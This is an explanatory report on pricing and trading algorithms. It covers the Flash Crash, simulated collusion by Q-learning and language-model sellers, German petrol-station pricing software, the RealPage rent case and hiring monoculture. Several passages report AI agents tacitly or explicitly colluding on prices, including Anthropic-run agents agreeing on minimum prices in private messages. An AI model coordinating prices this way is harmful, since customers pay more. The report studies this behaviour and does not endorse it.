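To test whether the high-frequency traders had behaved unusually, Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price. The relationship didn't change significantly while the market fell. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues had concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the 2017 version, the researchers were more careful about cause and effect, since holdings and prices influence each other. Under either reading, the programs could take part in a crash without malfunctioning, by trading as they had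 on the three calmer days before.

In 2015, five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing in the E-mini market. His fake sell orders, some of them placed on the day of the crash, made selling pressure look greater than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016. What had looked like a pure accident therefore included deliberate manipulation, but his plea doesn't establish how much of the fall he caused. The fund's sale and the limited holdings of the high-frequency traders are documented independently of his case. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", and that judgement still looks right.

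### Price limits after the crash

The SEC brought in circuit breakers for individual S&P 500 shares within months of the crash, and regulators banned stub quotes. In 2013, a permanent system called limit up-limit down began to replace the first circuit breakers. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

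These limits work without anyone knowing which programs are interacting or why. They also bind every trader, so no firm loses business to a less cautious rival. But a short pause helps only if the price has moved for no good reason. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the E-mini's five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news.

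Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the new limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading.

### Trading programs that learn

A learning program might have avoided the book spiral, because a seller that learns from sales gets no reward for asking $3 million. But learning can lead to a different problem, in which programs learn to compete less because it earns them more. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied this in simulated financial markets. Shops' pricing algorithms raise similar questions.

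The model builds on one the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Some traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, which partly hides the informed traders' orders. The more the informed traders buy, the more the price rises towards the true value, and the less profit remains for them.

A simplified, invented example shows why restraint is profitable. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by $1. If one buys x thousand shares and the other y thousand, the first earns x(10 − x − y) thousand dollars. The first earns the most when x = (10 − y)/2. If both traders maximise their earnings this way, each buys 3,333 shares, the Nash equilibrium.

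| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

Both traders gain if both buy less, but each would gain more by buying more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the rest of the market loses because the price ends up $5 below the true value instead of $3.33 below it.

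Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders in their model with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, according to the paper's discussant, Yang (2025). A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation, updates the score after seeing the result, and increasingly picks the action with the highest score. The programs interacted repeatedly in the same market and came to earn supracompetitive profits, meaning profits above those in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

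Two mechanisms produced this result. In the first, programs learn to trade cautiously while the price looks normal, and aggressively for a while after an unusual price move. This makes it unprofitable for a program to break from cautious trading, but only if the price reveals its large order clearly enough. The second mechanism needs no threat of punishment. When results are noisy, an aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then gives that trade a low score and stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. A cautious trade that scored too high through good luck does get corrected, because the program keeps using it. If all the programs share this bias, they all drift towards caution.

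Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion. He argues that the word implies a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself rules out agreement and intent. This is a reasonable objection to assigning blame, especially for the second mechanism, in which the programs are simply bad at learning. But other investors would face the same less accurate prices whatever the cause was called. A better reason for caution is that the evidence comes from a simulated market with fixed rules. In real markets, rivals come and go, and a newcomer can profit by trading on information that the cautious programs have left out of the price.

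### What financial regulators fear

Regulators worry about this kind of collusion, but they worry more about many firms trading in the same way. Suppose that twenty funds each use a model that sells on one day in twenty. If the models are unrelated, about one fund sells on a typical day. If all twenty funds use the same model, they all sell on the same day. Employers who screen applicants with the same model face a similar problem.

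The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed correlated trading among its main concerns about AI. It reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI. Regulators may therefore find it hard to tell how many firms depend on the same model until those firms trade alike.

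The Flash Crash suggests that counting shared models would not be enough to identify systems that might act together. The firms whose systems paused on 6 May 2010 had set their own limits, but the same sudden fall in prices crossed all those limits at once, so the firms withdrew from the market together.

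## Rival pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Both sellers of the $23.7 million textbook used fixed pricing rules. Other pricing programs try out different prices and learn from the profits. In simulations, such programs can settle on high prices without exchanging messages with their rivals, and a study of German petrol stations found signs of the same behaviour. Language models can also keep prices high, but the outcome depends heavily on what information each seller's model receives.

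### The Bertrand game

Economists study this question with the Bertrand game. In each round, all sellers set their prices at the same time, customers buy, and sellers collect their profits. If the products are identical, a seller who undercuts the others by a penny takes every customer, so the Nash equilibrium price is at or just above cost. If the products differ a little, a seller who charges more keeps some customers, so the equilibrium price is higher.

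In an invented example, two shops buy kettles for £20 each. In a week, each shop sells 80 kettles, minus two for every pound it charges, plus one for every pound the other shop charges.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A sells | B sells | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £40 | 40 | 40 | £800 | £800 |
| £50 | £50 | 30 | 30 | £900 | £900 |
| £40 | £50 | 50 | 20 | £1,000 | £600 |

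The Nash equilibrium price is £40, while a single owner of both shops would charge the monopoly price of £50. If the shops competed only once, each would do better to undercut a rival charging £50. But they compete every week. If shop A cuts its price to £40 and shop B follows the next week, A earns £100 more this week than if it had stayed at £50, but £100 less in every later week. Both shops may stay at £50 without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

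The profit-gain index measures how close sellers come to monopoly profit:

Δ = (actual profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. If both shops charge £45, each sells 35 kettles and earns £875, so the index is (875 − 800)/(900 − 800) = 0.75. The price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but the shops earn three quarters of the extra profit available under monopoly.

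### How Q-learning programs arrive at high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs play this game against each other. Like the simulated traders described earlier, each program keeps a score for every action in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. Each program chooses from 15 prices, so there are 225 possible situations and its table holds 3,375 scores (225 × 15). The programs have no built-in model of demand and no instruction to cooperate.

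In each round, a program goes through the same steps:

1. It looks up the scores for the two prices from the previous round.
2. It charges the price with the highest score or, some of the time, a random price.
3. It receives its profit and sees what the other program charged.
4. It updates the score of the price it has just used and leaves all the others alone.

The update rule is

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

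The learning rate α sets how much each new result counts, and δ sets how much the next round matters compared with this one. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95.

The kettle shops show how this rule can teach a program not to cut its price. A profit of £900 in every round is worth 900/(1 − 0.95), or £18,000, on this scale. Suppose that the score for cutting to £40 is £17,000. The program tries the cut and earns £1,000, but it lands in a situation where the best score is only £16,000, because its rival has usually answered cuts with cuts. The new score is

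0.85 × 17,000 + 0.15 × (1,000 + 0.95 × 16,000) = £16,880.

The score falls even though the cut brought in an extra £100 that week.

The programs start by choosing every price at random, then choose at random less and less often. With the main experiment's settings, a program picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and less than 2% of the time after a million. A session ends when the best price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

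Calvano and colleagues repeated this for 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average profit gain was always between about 70% and 90%. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, it was 85%. Each unit cost the sellers 1, the Nash price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78.

Adding sellers reduced the profit gain, but only to 64% with three and 56% with four. With two sellers, the gain was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, although economists usually expect unequal sellers to find it harder to coordinate.

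### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise their profits. Collusion requires programs to remember past prices, so that they can respond to a rival's cut, and to value future profits, so that the prospect of a response deters cutting. Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by removing each condition. Programs without memory made only small profit gains. When δ, the weight placed on future profits, was lowered from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell from 85% to 16%.

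They also took pairs of trained programs and forced one to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54. The first program also charged a low price in that round, although its rival's last price had been high. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

Economists call such a response punishment. It reduced the total profit of the program that first cut its price by about 3 to 4%, with later rounds given less weight, and made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the new price before raising their prices again, which would not be expected if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

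The return to high prices is as important as the punishment. Programs that explore at random will eventually undercut each other, and if every cut led to a permanent price war, high prices would not last.

### Doubts about the Q-learning results

With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds of training on average before their behaviour settled. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, and about 19 months for one that changed them every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow, but add that prices start to rise much earlier. A company could also train its program in a simulation beforehand, although the simulated rivals might not behave like the real ones.

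The results also depend on how the programs are designed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which even small details, such as the rule for exploration, changed the outcome.

Other learning methods often lead to competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in all 28 possible pairings, including each method against itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which gives a bonus to prices it has rarely tried. When two UCB programs were paired, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

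These tests show that learning from profits is not enough by itself to produce high prices. They don't refute the earlier result, because none of the seven methods was Q-learning and the products were identical, which makes undercutting much more rewarding than in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated.

Slow learning can hurt customers even if the programs end up competing. Some of the seven methods use the rival's price to work out what each of their other possible prices would have earned, and pairs of programs using these methods reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Pairs without that information typically took about 600,000 rounds.

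### German petrol stations

Petrol stations are a good place to look for the same effect outside simulations. They change prices often, and German stations' prices are public, so a program can follow its rivals closely. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied stations' margins after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

The stations did not announce whether they had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of the same study, describe the four signs they used:

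- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how fast it reacted to competitors' changes
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

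A station might buy pricing software just when it expected to earn more anyway, so comparing adopters with other stations could not isolate the software's effect. The researchers therefore estimated that effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for the software, and its decision depends less on conditions at any one station. This method can still mislead if the brand changed something else about its pricing at the same time.

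By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all of the stations had adopted.

This pattern is easier to explain if the software changed how stations reacted to one another than if it merely forecast demand better. Better forecasts would also help a station that had no competitor, or one whose competitor still set prices by hand. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price increases did not change. If the station across the road matches every cut at once, a cut wins few new customers and lowers the margin on all the existing ones. A station whose competitor reacts slowly can still gain by undercutting, which would explain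 why one adopter was not enough.

The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Clark and Ershov put the increase in margins at almost 40% where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms. A year later, the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gave a figure of 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. At these rates, a station that had earned 8 cents a litre would earn between 2.4 and 3.2 cents more.

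### Language models as sellers

A language model starts with some knowledge of pricing because its training text includes plenty about markets and price wars. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a Bertrand game. Each round, a model received the recent price history, including its rival's prices, and named its next price. Prices settled above the competitive level. According to Keppo and colleagues, different wording in the instructions changed how far prices rose, but they stayed above the competitive level. They also stayed above it when the products differed in quality or demand fluctuated.

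In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a pricing game it ran with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

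Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The agreement on minimum prices clearly was collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price. Whether the matching prices show collusion depends on how far they were above the wholesale cost.

### Sellers with different models, data or goals

Most of these experiments paired identical sellers. Keppo and colleagues varied one difference between sellers at a time, starting from a simple model of tacit collusion. In that model, a seller keeps its price high only if it gives enough weight to future profits and expects its rival to notice a price cut.

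If one of the kettle shops cuts its price from £50 to £40, it gains £100 now and loses £100 in every later week. Staying at £50 therefore pays if δ, the value a shop places on a pound next week relative to a pound now, is at least 0.5. Both shops have to meet this condition, so one impatient shop is enough to end the high prices. If the rival detects a cut only one time in four, the future loss is less likely, and δ has to be at least 0.8.

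For the experiments, Keppo and colleagues used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the same demand formula as Calvano and colleagues. They made each seller patient or short-sighted through its instructions. Each pairing played ten games of up to 1,000 rounds, and a game stopped early once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

The table's last column converts the reported prices into the profit-gain index, on the assumption that both sellers charged the average price.

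| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Approximate profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| Both patient, one larger model and one smaller | $1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| One sees its rival's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |

Differences in patience and data clearly weakened collusion, but much of the extra profit remained. The simple model predicts that one completely short-sighted seller would bring prices down to the competitive level, yet a pair with one such seller still kept about half of the monopoly gain. Unequal data did not end collusion either, possibly because a seller that can't see its rival's price may still notice when its own sales drop.

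A difference in size between the models hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. But 1,000 rounds are very few for a Q-learning program, so this result is weak evidence of what the pair would do later.

More sellers also made collusion harder to sustain. Three language models reached a price of $2.00, four reached $1.63, and five failed to settle and ended at about $1.51. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market. With five sellers it would be about $1.31 if the other demand settings stayed the same, which would put $1.51 about 15% above it. Keppo and colleagues report a gap of only 3% because they compare $1.51 with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Five sellers still competed harder than three, whose $2.00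 equals the monopoly price by the same calculation.

### What information the model receives

Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of language model can compete hard or keep prices near the monopoly level, depending on how its owner sets it up. In one set-up, similar to that of Fish and colleagues, the model sets a price every round and sees the full price history, including its rival's prices. In another, which is cheaper to run, the model receives a summary of its own results without the rival's prices. Only every 25 or 50 rounds, it makes a plan that assigns a probability to each possible price, and a simple program draws the actual prices from that plan.

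When the products were identical and both sellers used the full history, customers kept 15% of the total gain from trade. When both used the 25- or 50-round plans, customers kept 95%.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the set-up at a time, in a market with slightly different products, to find out which one made the difference. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between actual and competitive prices, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. Each version had only five runs, and some results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

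Hiding rivals' prices therefore has some experimental support as a remedy, and this is consistent with Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data. But it doesn't always work. In a single run with identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired a model that saw all prices with one that saw only its own results. The better-informed model kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. The average price was 0.26, while competitive prices were below about 0.13 and the highest allowed price was 0.36. The model with less information earned 71% of the profit.

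A language model can also push up prices when its rival is a very simple program. In another single run, the rival raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the language model charged the same price as this program. Equal prices split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and raised its price again. Both sellers reached the highest allowed price in round 21, through a feedback loop much like the one that drove up the price of the textbook.

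### What this means for real markets

High prices are most likely where there are few sellers, each can see the others' prices, and all react quickly using similar software. Petrol stations often meet all these conditions. An online market with dozens of sellers, different programs and frequent newcomers meets few of them. In markets between these extremes, the results from Keppo and colleagues suggest that differences between sellers reduce the harm but don't remove it.

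Language models weaken the objection about training time. The patient pairs that Keppo and colleagues tested took about 195 rounds to settle, which is just over six months for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Some companies have begun to use such models. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, but note that these uses are too recent to provide much public data. The case against language models therefore still rests on simulations, while the German study provides field evidence about older software.

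A shop may have a good reason to adopt a language model even if it has no interest in high prices. In tests by Bichler and colleagues, a model that planned in blocks of 25 rounds earned over 70% of the profit against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. Customers may benefit at first, but if the other shops also buy language models, and those models see everyone's prices, customers may end up paying more than before.

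Hiding prices is also harder in practice than in an experiment. Germany, France and Spain publish petrol prices, which lets drivers find the cheapest station but also lets pricing software detect every cut. If a regulator ended publication, drivers would find it harder to compare prices, while station owners could still read nearby rivals' signs.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software before companies use it, by simulating a rival's price cut and recording the response. Such a test would have shown that the algorithms in the Q-learning experiments punished price cuts. For language models, the test would have to cover the whole set-up and several kinds of rival, since the model alone doesn't determine the price.

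Most competition laws target agreements between companies, so software that arrives at high prices independently may break no rule. Whether competitors use the same program therefore matters, because a shared program could pass information between them. The German study could not establish whether competing petrol stations did so, and Clark and Ershov want authorities to find out which software each station uses.

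## Landlords who set rents with the same program

Competing landlords in the United States have certainly shared pricing software, as competing petrol stations in Germany may have. RealPage, a Texas software company, recommends rents to many of these landlords, and White House economists (2024) estimated that landlords used one of its algorithms for nearly one in four apartments in multi-unit buildings. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) describes the case as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

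### How the program worked

To use the program, landlords had to share information that competitors normally keep private, including the rents they charged, their discounts and their upcoming vacancies, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026). Discounts matter because an advertised rent can hide a price cut. If a landlord advertises an apartment at $1,800 a month but gives the tenant two months free in the first year, the rent averages $1,500 a month that year. Rivals can find only the advertised rent, while a program with access to the lease can account for the discount.

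The definitions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describe how the software used such data. One product, AI Revenue Management, predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment and how likely an existing tenant was to renew. RealPage's software recommended rents for groups of similar apartments, and could limit how far a recommendation moved from the previous day's. Landlords could accept or reject each recommendation, or set the software to automatically accept any price within certain limits.

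The department alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' confidential data both to train its models and to produce daily recommendations. It said RealPage "replaces competition with coordination", as quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). RealPage denies this, saying that customers can reject any recommendation and that the software recommends decreases as well as increases.

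### Why a common supplier can align prices

Secret discounts normally make high prices hard to sustain, because rivals can't respond to a cut they don't notice. A program that receives every landlord's leases can detect a discount at once and adjust the rents it recommends to the other landlords, without any of them talking to each other or seeing each other's data.

Prices can also rise without any confidential data. Suppose the two kettle shops from the earlier example buy the same pricing program, which always changes both prices together. As before, each shop loses two sales a week for each pound it adds to its own price and gains one for each pound its rival adds.

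| Price change | Shop A's sales | Shop A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at £40 | 40 | £800 |
| Only A goes to £45 | 30 | £750 |
| Both go to £45 | 35 | £875 |

The program never observes the middle row. In its data, each extra pound costs a shop one sale instead of two, so it estimates sales as 80 − p, where p is the price. It then looks for the price that maximises

(p − 20)(80 − p),

which is £50, the monopoly price. The program has mistaken the effect of two price changes for the effect of one. Neither shop has agreed to anything, and nobody designed the program to raise prices.

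This example is invented, and the Department of Justice based its case on shared data instead. But the example shows that removing confidential data from a common program does not guarantee competition.

### The effect on rents

The most detailed estimate comes from Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They collected data by hand on which management companies had adopted pricing software, and combined it with rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. RealPage bought its main competitor's product in 2017, and Calder-Wang and Kim put its market share at more than 80%.

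Calder-Wang and Kim start with a model of how renters choose between buildings. If tenants readily move when the rent goes up, a landlord who maximises only its own profit can charge little above cost. If landlords who use the same software maximise their joint profit, they can charge more, because some of the tenants who leave one building move to another in the group. Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether separate or joint profit maximisation fitted the observed rents better. The test favoured joint maximisation, with an average extra markup of $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, which would be about $1.26 billion a year.

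White House economists also tried to isolate the effect of coordination and got a much higher figure, about $70 a month. One possible reason for a low figure is that buildings have a fixed number of apartments. A nearly full building can take few of the tenants who leave a more expensive rival, according to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. The building was therefore already a weak competitor, and the two landlords gain little by coordinating.

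Landlords explain the software differently. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the landlords' association AAMD, points out that rent lost while an apartment stands empty can never be recovered. It says the program only recommends raising rents when apartments go quickly and lowering them when they don't, which saves landlords trial and error. RealPage goes further and claims that its data historically pushed rents down (The Real Deal, 2025).

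The evidence supports part of this defence. Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters responded faster to the market, lowering rents in downturns and raising them in recoveries. But a faster response doesn't by itself explain the extra markup, which they estimated separately. A stronger objection is that shared information might raise prices without collusion, for example if each landlord learns that demand is strong and independently charges more. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, presents a model to separate the two effects. The $25 estimate is reasonable evidence of coordination, but it depends on a model of behaviour and can't prove that landlords agreed to coordinate.

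### Agreement and parallel pricing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Companies do not violate Section 1 by charging high or even identical prices if each chose its price independently.

Courts look for evidence of an agreement beyond the fact that prices moved together, because similar rents may reflect similar costs. A judge can order companies to stop making deals, but an order to ignore public prices would also prevent ordinary competition, since a landlord who cuts rents to match a competitor has to look at that competitor's prices.

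| Conduct | Is there an agreement? | Position under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Two landlords agree on rents by phone | Yes | Illegal |
| A landlord matches a rival's advertised rent | No | Generally legal |
| Competing landlords give private data to one program and largely follow its recommendations | Disputed | The RealPage allegations have not reached a verdict |
| Separate programs learn from public prices to keep their own prices high | No | Generally legal |

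The Q-learning programs described earlier belong in the last row. Their owners made no promises and exchanged no private information, and each program responded only to prices it could observe. Customers could pay as much as under a cartel, but there would be no agreement for a court to punish.

A common supplier makes an agreement easier to find, because every landlord has signed a contract with it. In a July 2026 filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that landlords agree with RealPage to align their pricing when they license the software and share data to run it. The department said landlords understand that aligned pricing is the likely effect, and its theory doesn't require them to have met.

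How much control the landlords gave up also matters. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge let most of New Jersey's case proceed because the state alleged that all but one landlord had largely handed over its pricing decisions to RealPage. The judge did not decide whether the allegation was true.

### The federal settlement

RealPage and the Department of Justice announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. It places detailed restrictions on the software but lets RealPage keep recommending rents to competing landlords.

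| Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Daily recommendations | No confidential data from other owners' buildings, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack data of their own |
| Training the models | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Rents in the training data | RealPage may use other owners' confidential rents only to predict whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer |
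| Location | Models may not identify geographic effects more finely than by state |
| Limits on daily price changes | The same percentage up and down, chosen by the landlord |
| Automatic acceptance | Only within limits that the landlord has set |
| Rejected recommendations | No penalties for rejecting a price and no rewards for accepting one |

The rule on daily limits, which lawyers call symmetrical guardrails, is easy to underestimate. Suppose a program may raise a rent by 5% a day but lower it by only 3%. If demand falls and the best rent drops from $2,000 to $1,600, the program takes eight days to reach the lower rent. When demand recovers, it takes only five days to climb back. Tenants therefore overpay for longer while rents fall than they underpay while rents rise.

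Another rule addresses rents that could align without any sharing of confidential data. If RealPage creates a demand curve for a building without using any landlord's records, it may not use the same curve for competing owners in the same metropolitan area. Two landlords whose programs start from the same estimate of demand would tend to reach similar prices.

The settlement also provides for an independent monitor, who Reuters reports will serve for three years. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*, paid no financial penalty. The court approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

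Critics attacked the deal immediately. One told Common Dreams, in *'Terrible for Renters'*, that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin reached a similar conclusion in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), telling landlords that they could continue "mostly with business as usual". Gail Slater, then head of the department's antitrust division, defended the terms on X as "as good as any relief we would get".

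Under the settlement, the program can no longer react to this month's leases in the building next door, which removes the most direct way it discouraged secret discounts. The critics are right that competing landlords can still share a supplier, and that models trained on pooled data can still influence their rents. The available estimates predate the new rules, so they can't show whether rents have fallen as a result.

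### The cases against landlords

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords and managers in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements with 41 of these companies, worth $359.9 million. The settling companies deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that legal fees and other approved deductions leave about $221.7 million, before the costs of notifying tenants and administering the settlements.

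The whole fund equals less than four months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies for all users of the software. The comparison is rough because the fund covers only some landlords and a later period. The formula for dividing the money uses higher estimates than theirs, with overcharges of 2% to 13% depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500.

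The changes in how landlords behave may help future tenants more than the settlement money. Landlords in the first group of 26 settlements also agreed to stop giving RealPage confidential data for use in recommending rents to their competitors, and to stop using its software if it relies on such data.

RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the tenants' claims against it continue. A separate case by nine states also continues, after a judge refused to dismiss it in October 2026. Two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each settled with a group of states for $7 million.

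The tenants' settlements also limit what some states can recover. According to *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* (Koenig, 2026), a judge ruled in July that the attorneys general of Washington DC and four states could still seek fines and court orders, but could not claim damages for residents the settlements already covered.

### New state laws

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all products and services, not just housing. It covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private. The law forbids using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others into adopting the recommended price, but it doesn't ban these methods outright. It also makes it easier to start a competition case under California law, because a complaint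 has to show that an agreement is plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York went further with a law that its governor signed in October 2025. It forbids companies to facilitate agreements between landlords not to compete, for example by licensing software for that purpose. It also forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function".

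RealPage challenged the law in court, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the law was too broad and restricted speech. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the provision on landlords. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge objected that the provision did not distinguish between public and private data. As she read it, a landlord could break the law by following the advice of a consultant who had only used software to analyse advertised rents.

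The judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent even when software produces it. She called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The rest of the law and the general competition laws remain in force, and the attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider.

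New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, may be harder to challenge because it focuses on competitors' nonpublic information and parallel pricing. Distinguishing between public and private data makes a law easier to defend in court, but it fits the economics less well, because a law limited to private data would miss cases like the German petrol stations, whose prices are public. Covering public data as well may catch landlords who only check what their neighbours are charging.

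## Employers who screen applicants with the same models

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, they make the same mistakes, and one in five qualified applicants gets no interview from any of them.

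In both cases, a qualified applicant gets two wrong rejections on average. When errors are independent, nearly everyone misses a few interviews and gets the rest. With the shared model, four qualified applicants in five get all ten interviews and one in five gets none. This is worse for applicants overall, because a first interview is worth much more to a job seeker than a tenth.

Algorithmic monoculture is many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm, or on very similar ones. It leads to correlated failures, in which many systems make the same error at once. Real employers fall somewhere between the two extremes above. Many buy from the same few suppliers, but a supplier may build a different model for each client. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms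 from one supplier, HireVue.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Employers can lose from monoculture too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would receive the same one.

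In this invented example, one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A firm's own staff rank her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks her last.

1. At first, both firms rely on their staff. The firm that chooses first hires her with a chance of 50%. If it misses her, the other firm has its own 50% chance. Together they find her 75% of the time, so each firm has a chance of 37.5%.
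2. One firm switches to the algorithm. Its chance is 70% when it chooses first and 35% when it chooses second, which averages 52.5%. Its rival's chance drops to 32.5%.
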